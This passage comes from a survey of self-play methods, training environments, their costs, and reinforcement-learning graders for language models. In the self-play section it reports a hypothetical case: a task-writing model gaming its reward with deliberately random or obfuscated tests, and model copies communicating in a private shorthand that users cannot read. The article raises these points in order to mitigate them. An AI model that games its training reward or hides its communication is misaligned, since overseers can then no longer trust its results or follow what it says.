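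The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a base model with extra pretraining on code, from 40.2% to 50.4% on programming and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model of the same size, which had practised on 57,000 human-written mathematics questions, scored 48.6%. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though the model had practised only on code.

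Absolute Zero gained 15 points in mathematics, while models that practised on human-written programming problems gained an average of only 0.65. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of those models started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37%. The two that started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero gained about four points, which is still far less than Absolute Zero gained.

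The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to practice questions. The starting models had already been pretrained on an enormous amount of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on that pretraining. The coder model began 3.6 points behind the general Qwen model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Gains rose with the size of the coder model, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker starting model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from practising on human questions. People also chose the three types of task, wrote the instructions for both roles and supplied the interpreter, which served as environment and grader.

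It isn't clear how much the learnability reward contributed. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and instead prompted the current model to write tasks, the average score fell by only 1.4 points. It fell by 3 points when they left earlier tasks out of the proposer's instructions, so variety seems to have mattered more than precise control of difficulty.

### R-Zero and its deteriorating answers

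Most questions can't be answered by running a program. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train on mathematics questions in ordinary language without any outside grader. They trained two copies of a base model in turn, one to propose questions and one to solve them. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

Let s now be the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, which is highest when half of the answers agree. A penalty is subtracted if the question is worded like others in the same batch. After brief training, the proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then practises on these and receives a reward whenever it gives the most common answer.

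This works for a while. After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.9%, and Qwen3-8B-Base's rose from 48.6% to 53.7%. Both scored higher than the same models trained with Absolute Zero, which used only coding tasks.

But the answers the solver learned from got worse. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model whose answers they treated as correct. The majority answers matched GPT-4o's 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

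One reason is that the questions became harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of first-round questions right but only 47% of third-round questions. A vote gives the right answer only if that answer is more common than any single wrong one, and on a hard question many attempts may contain the same mistake. Suppose three of ten attempts are right, five leave out the same minus sign and two go wrong in other ways. The vote then picks the answer without the minus sign, and training makes that mistake more likely. The proposer's reward adds to the problem because it is higher for questions on which the solver's answers often differ, and the vote is least reliable on those questions.

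The 4-billion-parameter model's performance dropped sharply in the fourth round, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model had peaked after the first. Wrong answers probably don't fully explain these declines. In a second check, against Google's Gemini, 71% of the majority answers were still right when the smaller model began to decline, but the larger model kept improving until only 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse was also reducing the models' variety.

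In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate two possible causes of such failures, the reward and the filter that decides which of the proposer's tasks enter training. With a strict filter, training stayed stable under every reward they tried, including one based only on the solver's agreement with itself. Without the filter, none of the rewards prevented collapse. Giving the proposer access to correct answers could make matters worse if the solver still learned from its own majority vote. The proposer then wrote cleaner tasks, which made the solver converge faster on consistent but wrong answers.

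### Self-play SWE-RL

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that self-play needs material from outside the model. In their thought experiment, a person with only a Python interpreter to learn from could master every detail of the language but would learn little of what real software contains. In their system, the proposer introduces bugs into real software projects and the solver repairs them. Both roles use the same weights and have a shell and an editor.

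Each task begins with a container, a packaged copy of a project with everything it needs to run. Nobody tells the proposer how to run the project's tests, so it has to explore the files and find out. It then submits five files:

- a patch (a list of lines to add and delete) that introduces the bug;
- a script that runs a chosen set of tests;
- a list of the files containing those tests;
- a small program that reads the output and reports which tests passed;
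- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests so that they no longer detect the bug.

If the project were the expense software, the first patch might remove the code that converts Swiss francs, and the second might delete the test that checks the conversion.

Before the solver sees the bug, the system runs consistency checks. The listed test files must exist in the original project and include every file that the second patch changes. The program that reads the test output must work reliably. Enough tests must pass on the original code. The bug must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of those tests fail. Weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. Finally, the system repairs one changed file at a time while leaving the others broken. Each repair must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.

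The system deletes the project's version history, which would contain the original code, and gives the solver the broken code with the weakened tests. The solver's only description of the bug is the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests that the proposer removed. In the example, the solver would see the test for converting Swiss francs and have to write code that passes it. The grader restores the original test files before running them, so the solver can't succeed by editing the tests. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

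If an attempt fails, the code it leaves behind can become a new task, which Wei and colleagues call a higher-order bug. This code contains both the original bug and a mistaken attempt to fix it, so it looks more like code a programmer might write than a file with a missing function does. They stop at second-order bugs because later ones would be more likely to overlap with existing tasks.

The proposer earns −1 if its bug fails the consistency checks. Otherwise its reward depends on the solver's pass rate s, usually over eight attempts. It earns −a if s is 0 or 1, and

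1 − (1 + a)s

for anything in between. Wei and colleagues set a to 0.8. At s = 0.125, or one success in eight, the reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.775. At s = 0.5 it is 0.1, and at s = 0.75 it is −0.35.

| Pass rate s | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the repetition penalty | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

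(For R-Zero, s is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, so it measures consistency and not correctness.)

R-Zero's preference for tasks with a 50% pass rate has some theoretical support. Huang and colleagues cite a result that the solver's distance from the best possible policy is at least proportional to the variance of its pass-or-fail score. For a pass rate s, that variance is s(1 − s), which is greatest at 50%. But a lower bound on the distance doesn't show that learning is fastest at 50%, and a task with a 10% pass rate leaves more room for improvement.

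In practice, the reward in Self-play SWE-RL favours a less extreme difficulty than the formula suggests. With only eight attempts, a bug that is very hard looks the same as one that is impossible. If the true pass rate is p, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8[p + (1 − p)⁸],

which is highest, at about 0.37, when p is about 0.26. A bug with a true pass rate of one in eight has a 34% chance of defeating all eight attempts, and its expected reward is only about 0.16.

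Wei and colleagues started with a checkpoint of Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter programming model, from before its reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. Both benchmarks describe the problems in ordinary language, and the model had not practised on problems described that way.

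For comparison, the researchers trained the same model in the same containers on tasks whose descriptions and tests were written or selected by humans. The self-play model stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. A small lead at any one point would be weak evidence, because the typical error in such comparisons on SWE-bench Verified is around 2%. Repeated leads add less evidence than they would in separate runs, because successive measurements of the same run aren't independent. Still, the result is good evidence that self-written bugs can be at least as useful for practice as human-written issues.

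Ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time, help explain why it worked. A model that practised only introducing bugs got worse at fixing them. One that practised only fixing bugs from earlier self-play runs improved, but less than one that kept writing new bugs. The instructions to the proposer also mattered. When told only to introduce a bug, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with bugs that undid past changes from the project's history worked best.

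By contrast, the learnability reward made almost no difference. The solver did nearly as well when the proposer just received +1 for a bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for one that didn't. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single noisy pass rate carries too little information about what made a bug hard, and that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste compute but do little harm. This result and the small effect of training the proposer in Absolute Zero suggest that the main benefit comes from a steady supply of new, valid tasks, at least for models that can already write them.

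Self-play SWE-RL removed the need for people to describe bugs and match those descriptions to tests, but it still relied on a lot of human work. Programmers had written the projects, their change histories and the tests used for grading. Engineers had built the containers. The researchers had worked out strategies for making good bugs and written them into long instructions, with minimum numbers of changed files and failing tests. The starting checkpoint had already learned to use a shell and an editor by imitating chosen examples. The method thus relieves a shortage of tasks where working environments and good tests are already available.

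### Tool use and longer tasks

A tool call is a structured command, such as a request to a booking service with a date and a destination. In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a proposer writes a user's request, a menu of available tools, and the call or calls it considers correct. The system never runs the tools. Automatic checks confirm that the proposed tool is on the menu, that the call has all the required arguments, and that their values appear in the request. The system also discards tasks if the solver's answers don't match the proposed answer often enough. These checks are a weaker safeguard than the Python interpreter, because an answer can pass them all and still be wrong.

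The method nevertheless raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on five benchmarks from 25% to about 47%. Training the same model on published collections of between 4,000 and 210,000 examples raised its average to between 44% and 46%. A 3-billion-parameter model, which started at 44%, gained only 4.5 points. These models had already been instruction-tuned, and people had specified the subject areas and how many tools and calls a task should involve.

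Some of the ablations conflict with the earlier results. Freezing the proposer lowered the score by 6 points and removing the difficulty reward lowered it by 4, perhaps because a model this small writes poor tasks until it is trained to write better ones. Using the same weights for both roles lowered the score by 17 points. R-Zero also did worse with shared weights, but Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL used them successfully, so Acikgoz and colleagues' conclusion that separate weights are essential seems too general.

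These systems still rely on a fixed kind of task or on environments that people built. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the proposer also writes the environment, as a Python program that sets up a situation, responds to each action and gives the reward. In a word-guessing game, for instance, the program would choose the word, mark the correct letters after each guess and end the game after six tries.

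The proposer also writes a hint, which may contain a useful insight or a plan but not the answer. The solver plays sixteen times with the hint and sixteen times without it, and the proposer's reward is based partly on

average score with the hint − average score without it.

A task that the solver never passes may be either hard or impossible, so tasks are scored on how much a hint raises the solver's pass rate. A task scores well if it becomes solvable with the hint, and scores nothing if it stays impossible or if the solver can already do it unaided. In the final version, this increase has a weight of 40%, and the other 60% depends on whether the solver's pass rate is close to the range between 40% and 60%.

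With SPADE, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters practised on its own games, and its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 58.3%. The model averaged 53.0% when it trained instead on a fixed collection of 400 human-designed environments with adjustable difficulty. About four fifths of SPADE's gain came from the four puzzle benchmarks most like its training games. Scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point, while science and programming scores rose by 5.4 and 4.1 points respectively.

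In a separate version, the proposer wrote simulated tools, a database that the tools could change, and three to five successive user requests. Practice in these environments raised the same model's score by 5.7 points on BFCL v4, which tests tool calls over several turns, and by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, which requires many steps. The researchers had directed the proposer towards the general type of task in these benchmarks but had not shown it any of the actual tasks. Scores rose most on the benchmark that most resembled the generated environments.

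In existing software, a proposer often can't tell from the first screen which tasks are possible. In Liu, Belli and colleagues' *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores the environment first, announces a task and then carries it out. The system saves the environment's state after each subtask the proposer reports completing, and again at the end. The final state becomes the correct answer. The solver starts from the beginning and receives only the instruction.

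In expense software, the proposer might find a hotel bill, enter it, attach the receipt and submit the report, then write an instruction describing what it did. The task must be possible, because the proposer has just completed it. A solver earns 1 if it matches the final state, and otherwise earns the fraction of the subtasks it completed. Two failed attempts can therefore receive different scores, so GRPO can learn from them even when no attempt succeeds. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, this reduced the share of attempts with a score of zero from 39% to 22% by the end of training.

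| Environment and model size | Before training | Explorer-Zero | Human-written tasks | Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: household tasks in text, 4 billion parameters | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld: science experiments in text, 4 billion | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld: everyday apps, 30 billion | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

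On AppWorld, self-play comes within 3 points of training on human-written tasks, a gap not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. AppWorld's creators reported spending five months of human effort generating its data. The last column shows that human tasks still helped in all three environments, and people also built the environments.

The agent reached only 29.5% when the proposer wrote tasks from a description of AppWorld and the solver's most common final state served as the correct answer. Having the proposer explore first and grading the solver against the proposer's saved final state raised this to 45.8%, and adding subtasks raised it to 59.7%. However, the saved state can be a wrong answer, because the proposer may not have done what its instruction asks. If the proposer enters a hotel bill as a meal but tells the solver to file it correctly, a solver that follows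 the instruction will fail. The system checks that the apps and objects named in the instruction appear in the proposer's attempt, but that wouldn't catch this error.

### Where self-play stalls

A proposer that draws only on its own weights tends to repeat itself. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes how tasks drift towards neat, familiar ones that resemble the model's pretraining data and away from rarer, harder ones. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the variety of R-Zero's questions stagnated early, although standard measures based on wording did not show it. R-Zero's own repetition penalty also compares wording, so a proposer could probably avoid it by rewording the same problem.

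SPADE's proposer normally works from human documents. For the games, these are about 15,000 web pages, textbook passages and forum posts on mathematics and science. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the system with only these documents removed. Late in training, the proposer wrote the same task about a rotating maze 41 times in a row. By their measure, every 100 environments contained the equivalent of only 4 distinct ones, compared with 68 with the documents. The model's best average score was 53.5%, down from 58.3% with the documents.

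The documents supply subjects and ideas that the proposer might not generate alone, so human text remains useful even when it contains no tasks. Other researchers have based self-play on questions about documents or on web searches. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses less human material. It adds a few human-written examples to R-Zero's loop, and the solver practises on both these and the proposer's questions.

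Varied environments aren't enough to improve the solver either. When SPADE's proposer still had the documents but received no training and no record of its earlier environments, the new ones were as varied as before, but the solver's score fell from 50.2% to 40.5%. Training on a fixed set of environments written in advance by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, brought the solver to 53.0%. Even the full system produced many environments that were of little use for training, since by the end of training only about a third had a pass rate between 20% and 80%.

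Some models keep improving for longer. In Tool-R0, the smaller models levelled off or declined slightly after about three rounds, while the 3-billion-parameter model was still improving after five. *MM-Zero* (2026) likewise reports that a model trained on self-generated visual problems was still improving in its fifth round. Five rounds are too few to show that improvement would continue indefinitely.

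Wei and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that a proposer, the model that writes the practice tasks, would write useful ones. A chess player can win more often only by playing better, but a proposer gets its highest reward by keeping the solver at a particular pass rate, whether or not the solver learns anything useful. It could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. If the rules required tests to give consistent results, it could make the outcome depend on the exact text of the solver's code, which would be just as unpredictable. If the tests were fixed, it could hide a random failure in the software and scramble the code until the solver couldn't find the failure.

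Even an honest proposer could get stuck on one kind of task. It might set multiplication problems and add digits as the solver improved. The difficulty would stay right, but the solver would learn only long multiplication. In software, it might hide the same type of bug more and more thoroughly, or chain together several moderately hard tasks of the same kind. Wei and colleagues don't report that their model adopted these strategies. They argue that a proposer might need to understand its own training situation to discover the more devious ones.

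They therefore recommend avoiding the kind of unlimited self-play that worked for AlphaZero, basing tasks on a large and varied body of real material, and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language without continued exposure to human writing, because two copies of a model can communicate in a private shorthand that its users wouldn't understand.

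## Where training environments come from and what they cost

Self-play generates tasks, but most systems that use it run in environments that people built, such as existing software projects or AppWorld's simulated apps. Environments are also the input that He and colleagues found most useful to add. AI companies buy environments from specialist vendors, extract them from public code and, increasingly, have models write them.

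### What an environment is made of

An environment usually consists of a container, which holds the software in a fixed starting state, and the tools the agent can use. Each task adds an instruction and a grader.

For a programming task, the container holds an operating system and a repository (a project's files and their history) at one commit, or saved version. The agent gets a shell and perhaps an editor. The instruction describes a bug, and the grader runs tests, some of which fail until the agent fixes the bug. *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that hosts environments, also describes a reference fix that the agent never sees. The developer uses it to check the task, since the tests should pass with the fix and fail without it.

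A business application takes more work. The maker of the expense software probably won't hand over its code, so a vendor writes a clone with the same screens and fills it with invented employees and receipts. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a common way to connect an application to an agent. A container holds the application and, on top of it, a small server. The server gives the agent tools such as click(x, y) and type(text), carries out each call in the application and returns what appears on the screen. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

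Barber and Denain say that one clone can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one, because setting up a repository at another commit costs little. A collection of 100,000 coding environments may therefore contain only about 100,000 tasks.

### What they cost

Most of the public information on prices comes from the 18 people whom Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026. Several of them said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Website clones cost about $20,000 each, and one interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Vendors charge four to five times as much if they promise not to sell the same material to anyone else.

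The cost of a clone matters less if the clone supports many tasks. With 200 tasks, a $20,000 clone adds $100 to the cost of each, but a $300,000 clone adds $1,500, which may be more than the task itself costs.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had considered spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for half a million tasks, or fewer if it also had to cover clones. That is still small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

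Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that had started selling environments by January 2026. They report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of cloned websites. At $20,000 each, 500 of these would cost only $10 million. They also believe that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen vendors, and that some buyers were acquiring failed startups just to get their private code.

Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the hardest part was producing more environments and tasks without lowering their quality, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. One founder said that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. Task writers may secretly have a language model write the tasks, and a grader needs many rounds of testing before it resists reward hacking. A researcher at an AI company complained that many of the environments vendors offered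 were useless because they were buggy copies of websites written by AI.

Interviewees expected the most growth in coding and in office work, including filing expense reports. They were less keen on mathematics. Math tasks are easy to make, but one founder said they don't improve other abilities as much.

### Whether cheap tasks waste computing

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay a lot for each task because they will spend a lot of computing on it. They estimate this cost from the length of an attempt. In August 2025, by their account, an attempt at one of the hardest tasks in use averaged around 100,000 tokens, and they expected about 500,000 within a year. They price the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for the output of its model Grok 4. Their reasoning is that a company that uses its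 chips for training gives up the chance to sell the same computing. One attempt would then cost $7.50. If each training run makes 64 attempts at a task, and the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is

$7.50 × 64 × 5 = $2,400.

| Assumptions | Cost per training run | Cost over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens, 64 attempts | $96 | $480 |
| 500,000 tokens, 64 attempts | $480 | $2,400 |
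| 500,000 tokens, 16 attempts | $120 | $600 |

The last row is there because Erdil and colleagues take their 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 attempts per question. The $15 price may also be too high, since some of the tokens in an agent's transcript are tool output, which the model reads but doesn't generate. The estimate is good enough to show that computing can cost as much as the task, but not that a task should cost thousands of dollars.

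Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to spend $100 on a task that will use $2,400 of computing. They predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely less on tasks generated automatically or made by large numbers of low-paid contractors. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments for software engineering, so it would benefit if customers agreed. The argument also assumes that expensive tasks are better. That is plausible when people write all the tasks, but a model might write good tasks cheaply, and a pipeline could discard the bad ones before training.

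So far the prediction looks half right. The highest prices in early 2026 were close to those predicted, but several developers have greatly expanded automatic production of environments.

### Turning existing code into environments

Programmers have published a huge number of repositories, many with tests, and each change to a project records a problem that somebody solved. SWE-rebench, a collection of programming tasks, uses these records. According to Kourabi and Patel, its pipeline started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project, usually with a description of their purpose) from about 30,000 repositories. It kept only accepted pull requests that described the problem adequately, changed more than one file, and added or altered tests.

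A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. The pipeline ran the tests in a container before and after applying the programmer's change. It kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and no test that had passed began to fail. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the pull requests.

SWE-smith gets more tasks from each repository by adding bugs to working code. It asks a model to write subtle mistakes, makes mechanical changes such as removing a loop, has a model undo past improvements, and combines several small bugs into a larger one. It keeps any bug that makes at least one existing test fail. The proposer in Self-play SWE-RL does a similar job, but SWE-smith doesn't train the model that writes the bugs. SWE-smith has produced 88,130 tasks in eight programming languages. R2E-Gym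 starts from real commits and has a model write the problem descriptions, so it can use changes that nobody described properly at the time.

Prime Intellect put 23 existing public collections, including these, into a common format in July 2026 and announced more than 365,000 environments. The total includes about 198,000 software tasks, 28,600 terminal tasks and 137,600 search questions. Almost all the search questions come without an environment, since the user has to provide the search tool. The total also includes some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers normally keep out of training so they can use them as tests.

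The release is more useful as evidence about quality. For several collections, Prime Intellect ran each task's reference fix repeatedly to find tests that gave inconsistent results. For some, it also ran the tests without any fix to find tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

| Collection | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (curated subset) | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
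| Scale-SWE (Python) | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE (seven languages) | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 (20 languages) | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Some of the losses in the last row occurred because the containers for whole programming languages no longer worked, and somebody could presumably repair those. But the headline total uses the unchecked numbers for three of these four collections, so about 28,000 of its 198,000 software tasks had failed the company's own filters. The checks also can't detect every bad task. For instance, tests that require the exact wording of an error message will pass the original fix but may reject an equally good one.

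Extracting training environments from public records works best in programming, because programmers publish both their code and the tests for it. Some other kinds of work, such as preparing expense reports, have no public repository of past examples with a test for each.

### Environments that models write

Where no such records exist, a developer can have a model invent the software. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub and over 20,000 invented ones, in areas such as financial trading and robot control. Models wrote the tasks and the criteria for success, and simulated the users and the tools. The tool simulator kept track of what each call had changed and sometimes returned errors. Another model graded the attempts, and Moonshot used the successful ones as examples for imitation, so the pipeline mainly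 produced demonstrations. For programming, where realism mattered more, Moonshot ran code in real containers, on a system that could run more than 10,000 at once.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used reinforcement learning in environments of this kind, but the simulated software was ordinary code, so no model had to generate its responses. DeepSeek gave an agent a category of work, such as planning a trip. The agent searched the web for relevant data, stored it in a database and wrote functions to query it, which became the tools. It then wrote a simple task, a program to solve it and a program to grade the answer. The solution program could get data only through the tools, not directly from the database. If the solution failed, the agent revised either the solution or the grader until the solution passed. It then made the task harder in stages, adding tools when needed.

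One resulting task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction appears twice. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner that day must cost less than 350 yuan in total. An agent has to search many combinations to find a plan that works, but a program can check a finished plan almost instantly.

DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that had written the tasks, succeeded in 12% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 62%. Models can therefore write tasks much harder than those they can reliably solve, as Absolute Zero's proposer did with Python programs.

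Invented environments were still a small part of the training material, however.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real repositories | Taken from GitHub |
| Solving problems by running Python | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
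| General tool use | 4,417 | Written by a model | Written by a model |

Only about 5% of the tasks had an invented environment. The software tasks came from millions of GitHub problems and their fixes, about 99% of which were discarded during extraction.

Other developers have since extended the approach. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an open pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, each with its own database, for activities such as shopping and travel. *Agent-World* (2026) takes its themes partly from the specifications of real MCP servers and uses an agent to search the web for data on those themes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) produces a working environment from only the name of an area of work, such as flight booking. For a separate set of tasks, it bases its tools on real ones, but a language model imitates their output during training because the real services have rate limits.

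*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) gives the fullest account of how far this has gone. DeepSeek trained its model specifically to write tasks, rewarding it for making them difficult and correct. To build a coding environment, one agent checks whether a project can run in a container, chooses a starting commit, and designs the task and its tests. Another installs everything and removes any traces of the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, an inspector reads their attempts for signs of a faulty grader or an unclear instruction, and a repair agent fixes any problems. This automates much of the checking that vendors told Barber and Denain was their biggest problem.

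DeepSeek used no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better data and environments. This strongly supports the view that environments currently matter more than algorithms, though it doesn't compare them with pretraining. DeepSeek also writes that its model's ability to construct tasks remains "far from perfect". Running the environments has become a large engineering project, with millions of containers active at once.

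### Changing an environment that already works

A model that writes an environment from scratch may get the grader wrong. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting a layer of software around an existing environment and leaving its original grader in place. One example is a household task in ALFWorld, "put a clean mug on the desk". The added layer can hide the mug in a closed drawer before the agent starts, or cut the description of the room to two sentences so the agent has to look around. It can also add a second job in the same house, such as heating a potato. The original grader still checks whether a clean mug is on the desk.

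A model chooses most of these changes by watching an agent's attempts and looking for weaknesses. It writes a modification, has the agent try again, and keeps the new version if it is hard but still solvable. (The researchers tested the joining of two jobs separately.)

The method's largest reported gain is 9.0 percentage points, on types of ALFWorld task that differed from those in training. But the agent's weights didn't change in that experiment. A model extracted written advice from the agent's attempts, and the agent read the advice before new tasks. Its pass rate was 70.4% with advice from the modified environments and 61.4% with advice from the originals.

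They also used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base in both versions of the environments. On familiar types of ALFWorld task, the modified environments raised the pass rate from 81.4% to 87.9%, but on unfamiliar types it fell from 89.6% to 88.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the pass rate rose from 66.0% to 67.4%.

A further test, again using written advice, compared sources of environments on SWE-bench Verified. An agent without advice solved 47.7% of the problems. With 300 environments to learn from, it solved 54.8% if they were modified to target its weaknesses, 52.1% if they were unmodified and 50.4% if they came from SWE-smith. By that point, adding more SWE-smith environments had stopped helping, which suggests that a large collection of similar bugs may be less useful than its size implies. The targeted environments also had the advantage of adapting to what the agent had already learned.

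### Transfer to real work

Cheap environments are useful only if what an agent learns in them carries over to real software. DeepSeek tested this with V3.2 by taking a checkpoint trained only by imitation and applying reinforcement learning only on the invented general tasks, which use invented databases and functions. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, three tool-use benchmarks with environments and tools that the model had not been trained on. Reinforcement learning on code and search alone, as in V3.2-Exp, did not improve these scores, even though those tasks use real repositories and real web searches.

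This is encouraging because it suggests that variety can matter more than realism. It also fits He and colleagues' finding that synthetic environments could outnumber real ones by about nine to one before performance fell by 5%. But a benchmark is a well-defined task with a grader. In τ²-bench, for example, the agent serves a simulated customer, and in DeepSeek's tests the customer was another copy of the model. Real customers and accounts departments are less orderly, and a tool-use benchmark alone can't show that an agent can deal with them.

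DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matched the leading closed models on benchmarks of terminal use and office automation after training on far more environments of this type. DeepSeek judges that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. It still trailed much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, as one would expect if environments teach procedures better than facts.

### What is still scarce

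The shortage has shifted from text to environments, and it is shifting again now that models can write environments. In programming, developers have more environments than they can easily check. For common office software, they can buy clones or have a model imitate the tools. Specialized fields are still short of material. *Micius-Flash* (November 2026) reports this shortage in training data for agents in scientific and industrial work. Its developers started with real situations from the semiconductor industry and had experts review them before an automatic pipeline turned them into environments.

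DeepSeek's pipeline likewise starts from real work. For general tasks, employees and outside partners use the latest model in their jobs and volunteer records of these sessions. The pipeline copies the tools that appear in the records and recreates situations where the model failed. Coding tasks come from similar sessions and from popular GitHub projects. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) also relies on human-made material, including public tools, documents and pull requests. Despite its invented tools, Moonshot probably also buys from the American data company Surge, according to Kourabi and Patel.

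Training environments need little human material compared with pretraining. A record of one failed expense report could become an environment in which an agent makes thousands of attempts. But a model that has never seen the company's software can't know that the software rejects dates from a closed month, and an environment without that rule would train the agent to expect the wrong thing. Automatic checks don't help much with this problem. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have well-established ways to test whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring its variety, complexity and realism.

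Companies that already see how people work therefore have an advantage. Barber and Denain mention Cursor, which makes a programming tool and can build tasks from its users' data. They also mention partnerships between AI companies and software makers such as Benchling, whose product biologists use. Google owns Docs and Sheets and doesn't need to clone them, although Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed Google's use of what it knows about the people who use them. Other companies are restricting access. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that shops there.

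## Graders, and what happens when they are wrong

Reinforcement learning depends on a grader to tell an agent's good attempts from its bad ones. If the grader rewards a wrong result (a false pass) or withholds the reward from a right one (a false fail), the model trains on a mislabelled example.

| Grader | What people provide | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A formal language, its library and a correct statement of the problem | Almost none in the proof, but the formal statement may not mean what its author intended |
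| Unit tests | Tests, usually for one known solution | Passes code that breaks something untested; fails correct code that differs from the original |
| Comparison with a known answer | The answer | Passes lucky guesses and bad reasoning; fails right answers in an unexpected form |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) that a model applies | The criteria, or expert answers from which a model can derive them | Passes vague or partial answers; overlooks faults that no criterion mentions |
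| A model's unaided opinion | Only instructions | Passes whatever the model finds convincing, including its own mistakes |

The table ranks graders from most to least reliable, with exceptions. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The agents did better when a model graded their answers than when a program looked for the exact wording of the known answer, presumably because the program rejected too many correct answers.

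### AlphaProof and its nearly perfect grader

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton cited as evidence for learning from experience, has about the best grader available. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. At each step it submits a command, and Lean either rejects the command or shows what remains to be proved. AlphaProof chooses which commands to try using a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero. It loses a point for each command, which encourages short proofs. A small program at the core of Lean checks the finished proof, and a separate final check confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

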